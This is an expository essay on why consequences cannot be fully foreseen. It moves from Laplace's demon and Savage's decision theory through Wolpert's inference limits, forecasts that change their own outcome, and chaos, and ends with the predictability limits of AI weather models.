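# Bounded foresight: why consequences can never be fully modelled, and how to decide anyway

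## What would it take to foresee every consequence of an act?

Some consequences of an act follow at once. Others, called downstream consequences, come about through a chain of further events, often long after the act. For example, a farmer who brings in an insect to kill a weed may find ten years later that the insect has moved to the crops. Bounded foresight means being able to trace only part of that chain when choosing how to act. Epistemologists, who study knowledge, ask how much of the chain anyone could trace, and decision theorists, who study rational choice, ask how to choose when only part of it can be traced.

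The classic picture of unlimited foresight comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). Laplace held that the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the one that follows. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyse all these data. This intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, would be uncertain of nothing and would see the future as clearly as the past.

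The demon needs exact, unrounded data about everything at one instant, exact laws covering every force, and unlimited computation to work out what the data and laws imply. It also needs a complete list of possibilities. Laplace did not mention such a list separately, and a being that already knows everything would have no use for one. But anyone who knows less has to reason about what might be the case, and can only consider possibilities they have thought of.

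Laplace did not expect human beings to achieve such complete foresight. He thought astronomers had come closest. Alexis Clairaut, for example, had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and had forecast its return for the spring of 1759. Yet the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence Laplace described. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that the two differ only in how much we know about them.

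He used probability to work with that ignorance. Suppose one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who knows only this should give a probability of one third to drawing black from the third urn. Someone who also knows that the first urn holds white balls should say one half, and someone who knows that the first two do can be certain of drawing black. The probabilities differ because the observers have different information about the same urns.

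Laplace also saw that probabilities shrink along a chain. If twenty witnesses pass a story from one to the next, and each is reliable nine times in ten, the probability that the story arrives intact is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, which is less than one in eight. It falls below one half by the seventh witness. He concluded that in human affairs, where each inference follows from the last only with probability, we are more likely to be wrong than right about very remote consequences. As a general rule, this multiplication gives a little too low a probability, since an outcome can often come about by more than one route and so happen even if one step fails. It is about right for a forecast that depends on one particular sequence of events.

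### The decision table

A chooser who lacks the knowledge of Laplace's intelligence needs a way to set out what she does know. The standard method comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972). In Savage's scheme, a *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person who chooses, and an *act* attaches one consequence to each state. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, in hand. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, the three acts have six possible consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs destroyed.

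The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use a case with more at stake downstream. A conservationist wants to rid the land of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or she can go on uprooting the plants by hand. Their table, with values invented here for the sake of the arithmetic, looks like this:

| | Moth would eat the pear (probability 0.9) | Moth would not eat the pear (probability 0.1) |
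|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Pear eradicated: 100 | Pear thrives, resources wasted: −20 |
| Carry on as before | Pear thrives: 0 | Pear thrives: 0 |

The expected value of an act is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, with *P*(*s*) for the probability of state *s* and *v*(*a*, *s*) for the value of what act *a* leads to in that state,

EV(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*), summed over all the states.

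Releasing the moth has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−20) = 88. Carrying on has an expected value of 0, so the conservationist should release the moth.

One argument for choosing by the average is that, over many independent repetitions, the average is roughly what a person gets. This argument gives little support to someone who will release a moth only once. Most decision theorists rely instead on a family of theorems, including one proved by Savage. They show that if a person's preferences among acts are consistent in certain ways (for instance, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), then she chooses as though she had probabilities and values and were maximising expected value. The theorems don't establish whether her probabilities are any good.

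### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

The conservationist can be ignorant in three quite different ways, and the table shows where each one sits.

Suppose other people have released this moth at a hundred similar sites and it ate the pear at ninety of them. She then faces *risk*, because she knows the probabilities but not which column she is in, like a roulette player. Without that record, she has the same two columns but doesn't know their probabilities. This is *uncertainty*, and in Savage's theory she uses her own degree of confidence instead. She may not need a precise figure. With these values, releasing the moth is the better choice at any probability above one sixth, so two advisers who put the probability at 0.3 and 0.9 would give the same advice.

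*Unawareness* is a fault in the table itself. The conservationist has not thought of the possibility that the moth might eat the pear and then start on native plants. If the table had a column for this outcome, with a value of −300 and 0.3 of the 0.9 probability she had assigned to success, the expected value of release would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) + 0.1 × (−20) = −32, and she should not release the moth. Her first calculation contained no mistakes, and she could not have told from its result of 88 that a column was missing. The table can also be missing rows, such as a targeted chemical spray that might be better than both of the acts she compared.

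Australians did release a moth against prickly pear in the 1920s, and it worked. Steele and Stefánsson note that other imported pest controls in Australia did not end so well. But unawareness does not always lead to a worse choice. Icelanders chose well when they built their first hydropower plant in 1904 rather than rely on imported coal, though they were unaware that limiting climate warming was one of the best reasons to do so.

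Savage answered a milder version of the problem, in which the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. He proposed splitting the states, so that two conditions of the egg and two answers to the culinary question give four columns, and the method then works as before. This handles any doubt the chooser can put into words, but no others. Decision theorists have since tried to extend the formal theory to allow for missing columns, the states the chooser has not thought of.

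### Small worlds and the grand world

If states can always be split, one might keep splitting them until the table includes every relevant distinction. Savage considered this using the idea of a world, his term for whatever object the person is uncertain about. Worlds vary in size. If the cook cares about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of a one-egg world. In the world of all twelve eggs, the same words cover 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. In the largest world, each state is an entire history of the universe, past and future. Savage calls the all-inclusive world the *grand world*, and a table for it would turn the demon's knowledge into a list of possibilities.

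Savage illustrated the two ends of the scale with two proverbs. Taken to its limit, "Look before you leap" would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life, in every detail and against every possible state of the world, and to choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. The opposite proverb tells them to cross that bridge when they come to it. In practice, people isolate a *small world*, a part of the problem small enough that they can look before they leap, and complete the table for that part. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them.

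Cutting a decision down to a small table leaves out later uncertainty, as Savage shows with a man called Jones, who is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The table treats these as three certain consequences, but the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on illness in the family and on inflation. Each consequence in the table marks where the chooser stopped asking what happens next, and is itself a gamble in the grand world. Savage suspected that this is true of every consequence anybody ever writes down.

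Stopping there can also distort the probabilities. Suppose we try to infer Jones's opinion about the summer from the bets he prefers, with the convertible as the prize. He thinks a warm summer and a cold one equally probable, but the car is worth 3 to him in a warm summer and 1 in a cold one. Savage's formula for the probability that his bets seem to express multiplies the real probability of each event by the value of the prize in that event, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the warm summer this gives (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75, although Jones's real probability is 0.5. His choices can satisfy every one of Savage's postulates inside the small world, so checking them for consistency will not reveal the error. Savage thought the danger of being misled this way was remote, but he could find no usable test for it that did not bring back the grand world, and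 he called this "ground for caution".

Savage had no rule for choosing a good small world. He thought the choice depended on judgment and experience, and observed that people mostly agree about it in practice. The economist Ken Binmore, in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), complains that many of Savage's successors have dropped the restriction to small worlds and treat his theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. Savage's text gives this complaint some support. He did think that looking before leaping was the right thing for a theorist to study, but only because people who take problems one at a time still have to look ahead within each one.

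### Good enough

Even a small world may contain too many possibilities for a person to work through. Savage's ideal chooser knows every mathematical fact that logic alone could settle, including the ten-thousandth digit of π. Real choosers soon reach the limits of what they can compute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an estimate by the philosopher John Pollock that a person who makes 300 decisions in a week, with only two options each time, has 2³⁰⁰ possible plans for that week. This is about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, and it excludes contingency plans.

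Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, worked out what this means for the theory of choice in two papers of 1955 and 1956. *Bounded rationality* is his term for sensible choice by someone whose information, memory and capacity to calculate are limited, and *satisficing* is the procedure he proposed for making such choices. Take a person looking for a flat. To optimise, she would list every flat on the market, score each one for cost, size, quiet and distance from work, estimate her chance of getting it, and pick the one with the highest weighted average. Much of that information does not exist, such as the probability that flat B will still be free if the owner of flat A turns her down. To satisfice, she decides what would be good enough, looks at flats one by one, and takes the first that passes. She does not need to estimate probabilities or remember the flats she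 has rejected. On the usual reading, Simon meant satisficing as the standard for judging how people choose, not as a second best for those who fail to optimise.

Critics have raised two difficulties with accepting the first option that meets a threshold. One is that the next flat might have been better, but any searcher with finite time has to accept that risk. The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to set the threshold. A buyer whose standard lets through the first car on the lot has set it too low, and working out the right level may take as much calculation as optimising would have. This is especially hard for a person facing a kind of choice for the first time. Someone who has looked at thirty flats knows roughly what a decent one costs, but nobody has comparable experience with the first release of a new moth.

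### Why choosing needs less than forecasting

Choosing an act is much easier than predicting the future, because the chooser only has to compare her options, and most of what she cannot predict is common to all of them.

Savage built this into his postulates. Where two acts lead to the same consequence in some state, that state has no bearing on the choice between them. His summary of the theory puts this in terms of value, saying that one act is at least as good as another if and only if the expected value of the *difference* between them (the first act's value minus the second's) is zero or more. Suppose that a flood may hit the conservationist's district next year and do damage worth 500, and that she has no idea how probable it is. If its probability is *q*, releasing the moth is now worth 88 − 500*q* and carrying on is worth −500*q*. She knows neither figure, but the difference is 88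 whatever *q* is. She can therefore ignore the flood, provided that it is as probable and as damaging whichever act she chooses.

A drought, however, would affect the moth. Steele and Stefánsson give the moth a 0.6 probability of eating the pear in a drought and 0.9 otherwise. With the values in the table, release is worth 52 in a drought and 88 without one. The weather changes the size of the advantage but not which option is better, so she still doesn't need a forecast. Savage called this pattern of reasoning the *sure-thing principle*. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won, so he buys it without waiting for the result. Savage admitted that such cases come along "all too seldom".

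Subtracting one future from the other removes everything that would have happened anyway, but leaves all the consequences of the act itself. The conservationist can ignore floods and elections, but she still has to know what a moth does to a landscape over fifty years, and she has to think of asking about the native plants. The remaining questions are how far ahead a person or machine can predict such consequences, and how she should choose when the ones that matter can't be predicted.

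## Could a powerful enough machine predict everything?

Any predictor that could help someone choose is part of the world it predicts, though Laplace wrote as if his imagined intelligence looked at the universe from outside. Whether the predictor is a brain, a computer or an institute of forecasters, its workings and answers are among the things that happen. That is enough to rule out a predictor that is right about everything, however fast its hardware or good its data.

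### A predictor inside the world

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist then at NASA, worked out the consequences. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, wanted results that would hold under any laws of physics, so he assumed very little about how a predictor works. Let *U* be the set of all histories the universe could have. Any fact about the world is then a function on *U*, because it has a definite value once the whole history is fixed. An *inference device* consists of two such functions:

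- The *setup function* *X* gives the way the device is configured in a history, including its program, its data and the question put to it.
- The *conclusion function* *Y* gives the device's final answer in that history, which is either yes or no.

Suppose a scientist wants to know some quantity Γ, such as the number of storms next June. The device *infers* Γ if she can get a guaranteed correct answer to any question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?" by setting the device up in the right way. More exactly, for every possible value γ there must be a setup *x* such that

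in every history *u* with *X*(*u*) = *x*, *Y*(*u*) is yes if and only if Γ(*u*) = γ.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates the definition with a world that has only three possible histories:

| History | Setup *X* | Answer *Y* | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

The scientist chooses setup 1 to ask whether Γ is 1. The history is then either a, where the device answers yes and Γ is 1, or c, where it answers no and Γ is 2. Both answers are correct. She chooses setup 2 to ask whether Γ is 2. The history must then be b, where the device correctly answers no. So this device infers Γ. The definition is generous because it counts correct answers even if the device reached them by accident, which makes a failure to meet it more striking.

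The quantity can also be the device's own answer, *Y*. The device is then asked, "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because its answer was not no. If it answers no, it is wrong again, because its answer was no. No setup can help, since both possible answers are wrong. Every device therefore fails to infer at least one quantity. This is a *diagonal argument*, a proof that every member of a class fails in some case, which is constructed from that member's own output.

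This is more than wordplay, because Wolpert turns it into a question about the future of the physical world. Suppose a computer must display its answer at ten o'clock. Each state the universe could be in at ten with "yes" on the display leads, by the laws of physics, to a state at noon. Call the set of those noon states *H*. The computer is then asked whether the universe at noon will be outside *H*. In a clockwork universe like Laplace's, it will be outside *H* exactly when the computer has answered "no", so the computer cannot be right.

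The result holds even if the computer has more time to calculate or unlimited computing power, if it answers after noon, or if somebody has written the correct answer into its program. It does not rely on quantum mechanics or on the growth of small errors. Wolpert concluded that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, since even a clockwork universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted the universe's future. The argument does not apply to an intellect outside the universe.

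### More than one predictor

A second machine can answer the question that the first cannot, for instance by reading the first machine's display. But the two machines together form a single device with a setup and a final answer, so there is some other question that the pair cannot answer.

Two separate machines cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly, either. Suppose machine A must predict whether machine B will answer yes, and B must predict whether A will answer no. If A answers yes and is right, B also answers yes, which is wrong because A did not answer no. If A answers no and is right, B also answers no, which is wrong because A did answer no. At least one of them must therefore be wrong. Wolpert proved this for any two devices that are separate in the sense that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

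He also considered a more demanding ability, *strong inference*. One device strongly infers another if it can work out what the other would conclude from any setup, much as one computer can emulate another. No two devices can strongly infer each other. Wolpert calls a device *universal* if it strongly infers all the other devices in its universe and infers every other quantity being considered there. It follows that a universe can contain at most one universal device, a result he jokingly suggested calling the "monotheism theorem". This is what he means in his abstract when he writes, more loosely, that no universe contains more than one strong inference device. The theorem doesn't show that a universal device exists. A physical one would need infinitely many possible setups and could be universal only for a moment, because the same machine a minute later counts as another device.

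All these results concern answers that are guaranteed to be correct, and some are much weaker for a predictor that only has to be right most of the time. Wolpert scores accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. When histories have probabilities, two separate devices predicting each other can both score arbitrarily close to 1. Their joint accuracy is limited again if their setups are statistically independent. With two equally probable setups each, the product of their scores cannot exceed 1/4. Each might score 1/2, for example, by answering one of the two questions about the other perfectly and guessing at the second.

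The limit on predicting a device's own answer does not weaken in this way. Whatever the probabilities, the device is always right about "Will your answer be yes?" and always wrong about "Will your answer be no?", so its average score is 0.

### Halting and shortcuts

In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing used a diagonal argument to find a limit on computers. Some programs stop and others run for ever. Suppose somebody wrote a checker, a program that could examine any program with its input and report which will happen. Somebody else could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops for ever if the checker reports "stops", and stops if it reports "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program. This is the *halting theorem*.

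Wolpert showed how to describe a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer, as an inference device whose setup includes the initial contents of the machine's memory. He regards his theorem as the analogue of Turing's, which is about programs for a machine with unlimited memory. Wolpert's theorem also holds in a finite universe and for devices more powerful than any Turing machine.

The halting theorem is about whether a program will *ever* stop, whereas someone making a decision usually needs to know what will happen by a certain date. She can find out whether a program will stop within a million steps by running it for that many steps. But a forecast that arrives at the same time as the event is useless, so she needs to know whether there is a quicker way.

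Some calculations have a shortcut. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 500,500 at once. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed that most systems with non-trivial behaviour have no such shortcut, a property he called *computational irreducibility*. He studied it in cellular automata, which are rows of cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and its neighbours'. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) states that for an irreducible system "there is no formula that directly gives step n".

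Under Wolfram's first definition, a process is computationally irreducible if the only way to know step *n* is to go through the *n* − 1 steps before it. *Explaining Emergence* points out that a calculation that went through *n* − 1 slightly different steps would count as a shortcut under this definition, although it saved no work. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a more robust definition and proved that if a process meets it, no computation of the *n*th state can be faster than simulating the process.

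Their theorem is conditional, and showing that a particular process in nature meets the condition is much harder. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises the question of whether no shortcut exists or we just haven't found one. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents the problem.

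It can be possible to predict the outcome of an irreducible process before the process ends. A computer can't skip any steps, but it can finish first if it performs each step faster than nature does. This is why simulated weather can run ahead of real weather. A forecaster may also need only a summary. A simple formula can give the pressure of a gas even if there is no shortcut to the exact positions of its molecules. Exact long-range prediction of an irreducible process therefore takes a lot of computation, because each further step has to be computed, but irreducibility alone doesn't make prediction impossible.

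### Predicting what people will know

Some consequences of an act depend on what people will discover later. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that this limits our ability to predict history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will come to know. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge.

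The argument depends mostly on its second step. Suppose someone tries to predict the wheel before it has been invented. A prediction detailed enough to show how wheels will change transport and war has to describe a wheel, so by making it she would already have invented the wheel. Popper thought this applied to any scientific predictor, including a calculating machine or a society of scientists working together. None of them can work out today a result they will reach only tomorrow, because they would then have reached it today.

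This argument leaves room for several kinds of forecast. A person can predict that doctors will find a treatment for a disease without knowing what it will be, perhaps because research on similar diseases has usually succeeded. She can also predict what someone else will learn, as a teacher does with a pupil. But she cannot state in advance the content of a discovery that is new to everybody, and the consequences often depend on that content. Popper accepted that social science can still make some predictions. Economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

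### Forecasts that change the outcome

Wolpert designed his noon question so that the answer affects the event. In social life this happens naturally, because people hear forecasts and act on them. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people who believe a forecast react in ways that make it false.

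In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Professor Moriarty and plans to take the train to Dover. If Moriarty foresees this, he will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. But Moriarty may foresee that too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover. Whatever Moriarty predicts, Holmes has a reason to do something else if he can work out what the prediction is.

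In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon replied separately in his work on election polls. They all accepted that a published forecast changes what people do, but asked whether a forecaster could allow for the change in advance and publish a number that would come true *because* people reacted to it.

Suppose that when a forecaster announces a turnout of *p*, people who hear that many others will vote become less inclined to bother, and the actual turnout is 0.7 − 0.4*p*. A forecast of 70% then produces a turnout of only 42%. If the forecaster announces 42% instead, turnout rises to about 53%. But some forecast must equal the turnout it produces:

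*p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, so 1.4*p* = 0.7 and *p* = 0.5.

If she announces 50%, half the electorate votes. In this example, she could find that number by trial and error if people kept reacting the same way. If she announced the last observed turnout each time, the numbers would be 70%, 42%, 53%, 49% and 51%, getting closer to 50%.

The general proof uses a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, but a graph is enough to show the simplest case. The horizontal axis is the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the turnout it produces, on the same scale. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal on which forecast and turnout are equal. Because turnout is always between 0 and 1, the curve cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, so a curve with no breaks must meet the diagonal somewhere. Each meeting point is a *fixed point* of the reaction. Grunberg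 and Modigliani applied the same reasoning to the price of a commodity, where suppliers' expectations affect how much they produce and therefore the price.

Critics objected that turnout is counted in whole people, so its curve has tiny breaks. In the example above, this would make the forecast wrong by about one vote. When there are only two possible outcomes, however, a break can make a correct public forecast impossible. Suppose a forecaster must announce whether a beach will be crowded, and everyone in town believes her and hates crowds. If she says "crowded", they stay at home and the beach is empty. If she says "not crowded", they go and the beach is packed. Neither forecast can come true, for the same reason that no device can correctly say whether its own answer will be "no". A forecast she kept private could still be correct.

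Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" if they do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If they all believe that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but it survives if they all believe that it is safe. Either forecast can come true if depositors believe it, so the forecaster's problem is being believed rather than finding a correct forecast.

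### Finding the forecast that comes true

To find the fixed point in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, a forecaster has to know the entire reaction to her forecast, including how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera objects that she may never learn the correct forecast, even if one exists. He also cites a 1964 study by Rothschild of a farm market in which the price never settled at its equilibrium if the public forecast was even slightly wrong. The fixed point may also not exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

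Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids both difficulties by letting the forecaster choose her forecasts partly at random and requiring them to be right only on average. Suppose beachgoers go if the forecast chance of a crowd is below 50% and stay at home otherwise. Any single probability she announces will be badly wrong. But if she tosses a coin each morning to choose between 49% and 51%, the beach will be crowded on about half the days, and her forecasts will average about 50%.

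Perdomo's forecaster learns from experience and does not need to know how people react. She uses methods designed to keep average errors small even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, then picks at random among the forecasting rules she used along the way. With the best of these methods, quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the error. The guarantee can cover particular groups as well as the whole population, and it holds even if reactions change abruptly from one forecast to the next.

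But Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass all such tests and explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is whatever forecasters announce. If they announce 50%, it fails half the time, and their record is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts say. Yet nobody could predict whether the bank will survive better than by tossing a coin. If they announce 0%, the bank always survives, and the forecast is both calibrated and informative. Because the forecasters are partly choosing the outcome, we can't conclude from a good record that they have discovered something about the bank or announced the right number.

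### The questions that matter for a decision

The diagonal arguments show that every predictor fails on some question, but that question may not be one that someone needs to answer to choose well. Wolpert wrote that his limits, though unavoidable, are often "not relevant", because people usually want answers to a particular set of questions. He also proved that for any one quantity there is a device that infers it.

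That result is less encouraging than it sounds, because his definition is so easy to satisfy. In one of his proofs, each setup of the device picks out one history of the universe, and the device outputs "yes" in that history and "no" in all the others. Nobody could build such a device or learn anything from it. The theorems don't rule out a machine that predicts what a moth will eat, but they don't help anyone build one either.

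A chooser can also avoid much of the trouble with self-reference, since she does not have to predict her own choice. The conservationist's table has probabilities for the states of the world but not for her acts. For each act, she asks what would follow if she took it. Her computer's forecast may influence whether she releases the moth, but it does not affect what the moth would eat after its release.

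Her neighbours, unlike the moth, can react to her forecast. If her plan relies on them continuing to uproot the cactus by hand, and she publishes a forecast that the moth will soon do this work for them, they may stop, and the cactus may spread before the moth has established itself. So she has to predict how they will react to the forecast itself. To predict what the moth will do, she needs good enough measurements and a good enough model of how insects and plants behave.

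## How fast do small errors spoil a forecast?

No instrument measures anything exactly, so every forecast starts out slightly wrong. Often this hardly matters. A clock that gains a second a day will be ten seconds fast after ten days, and a clock a thousand times more accurate will take a thousand times as long to gain as much. But in systems that physicists call *chaotic*, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so measuring that state a thousand times more accurately keeps the forecast useful for surprisingly little extra time.

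### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how small errors affect a forecast of the ball's path on an idealised pinball table. Three round disks of radius *R* stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least *L* between them. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, so its path can be calculated with school geometry. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

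Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a tiny distance *d*. The error grows like this:

1. The ball strikes the first disk at a slightly different point. Seen from the centre of the disk, that point has moved round by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
2. Because the disk is curved, its surface there is tilted by the same angle. The ball's new direction is therefore off by twice that angle, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two.
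3. The ball travels at least *L* to the next disk, and the true and intended paths separate all the way. When it arrives they are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart.

With Heninger's figures of *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error of one atom's width (about 10⁻¹⁰ m) grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path led to the centre of a disk, the other would miss it.

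The following table shows how many bounces it takes for the error to reach 2 cm if it grows exactly fivefold each time.

| Starting error | Bounces until the error is 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, and gains only about four more bounces.

Heninger concluded that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces. He argued that nobody can position a ball more precisely than an atom's width, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exactly its velocity can be. But the principle restricts an object this heavy less than he suggests. For an 80-gram steel ball, it would allow an error roughly ten million times smaller than an atom, which would add about ten bounces. A more immediate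 obstacle is that the ball and the disks are made of jostling atoms and have no perfectly sharp edges. The limit might therefore be 12 bounces or 22, which is very low either way.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If an error starts at size *ε* and grows at a rate *λ*, its size after time *t* is *ε* × e^(*λt*). It reaches the largest error we can tolerate, Δ, at time

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(Δ/*ε*).

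The growth rate *λ* is called the *Lyapunov exponent*. On the pinball table it is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If we set Δ to the typical error of a simple baseline, such as the historical average, then *T* is the *prediction horizon*, the time beyond which the forecast is no better than that baseline. Because *T* depends on the logarithm of the starting error, each halving of that error extends *T* by the time an error takes to double.

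### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is chaotic, and the usual estimate is that it can be predicted about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though it is often credited to the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled in five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and extrapolated the two-week limit from that rate.

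In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is a limit to how far ahead forecasters can predict, however much their measurements improve. If errors always doubled in five days, forecasters could gain five more days each time they halved their starting errors. But the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Small motions change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to the larger motions.

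Suppose that errors in storms take seven days to spoil the largest weather patterns, that errors in single clouds take three and a half days to spoil the storms, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller scale. Forecasters who measured everything down to the storms could predict the largest patterns seven days ahead. Measuring the clouds as well would extend this to ten and a half days, and adding the next smaller scale would extend it to twelve and a quarter. With each further scale, the total gets closer to 14 days but never reaches it. The horizon stays finite even as the starting error *ε* shrinks towards zero, because *λ* rises as *ε* falls.

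This claim is stronger than ordinary chaos, although people call both the "butterfly effect". The pinball player could in principle predict any number of bounces with enough precision, but Lorenz's forecaster could not get past the limit without perfect precision.

Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. Studies with fuller models, which Vonich and Hakim review, put the limit somewhat later. In one, cutting today's errors in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In others, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

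### Do AI forecasts break the limit?

In the last few years, neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead. They are also so fast that researchers can run experiments that used to be impractical.

Vonich and Hakim used one of these networks, Google's GraphCast, to look for better starting points. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they took the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere, made a forecast, compared it with what had happened, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. The adjustments improved every forecast and reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 of these cases, they adjusted the starting state to match 32 days of weather, and the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful by the usual standard for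 27.5 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist. They reason that if a forecast can follow the real atmosphere for a month, the atmosphere must be predictable at large scales for at least that long.

But the adjustments might have been making up for faults in GraphCast rather than correcting errors in the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the improvement was at most 21%. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced the error by 76%, almost the same as the 79% they got by adjusting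 the starting state, so a good fit did not show which of the two had been wrong.

Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The resulting starting states reduced GraphCast's error by only 31%, which suggests that much of the earlier gain was specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they can't tell meaningful correction from overfitting.

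Another reason for doubt is that AI weather models seem to lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that causes the limit Lorenz described. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran an AI model from almost identical starting states and found that the differences grew far more slowly than in a standard forecasting model. In a wider test, Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found no AI model that reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise.

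*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. In all four, uncertainty spread from small scales to large ones as expected, but the models had difficulty reproducing the fast initial growth. The evidence for this weakness is thin. The test covered five days from a single date, and in three of the models the small-scale uncertainty was already near its maximum at the first step. In the fourth, the uncertainty started small enough to grow but did not grow as expected.

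*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the missing butterfly effect and the accuracy of the forecasts: the training data leave out small, fast motions, so the networks learn how those motions affect large weather patterns on average, but not how they amplify errors. The researchers tested this on Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables showed something like the effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

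The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. Errors grew more realistically in the one-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. Some of that loss may instead come from the number of steps, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many and each one can add a new error.

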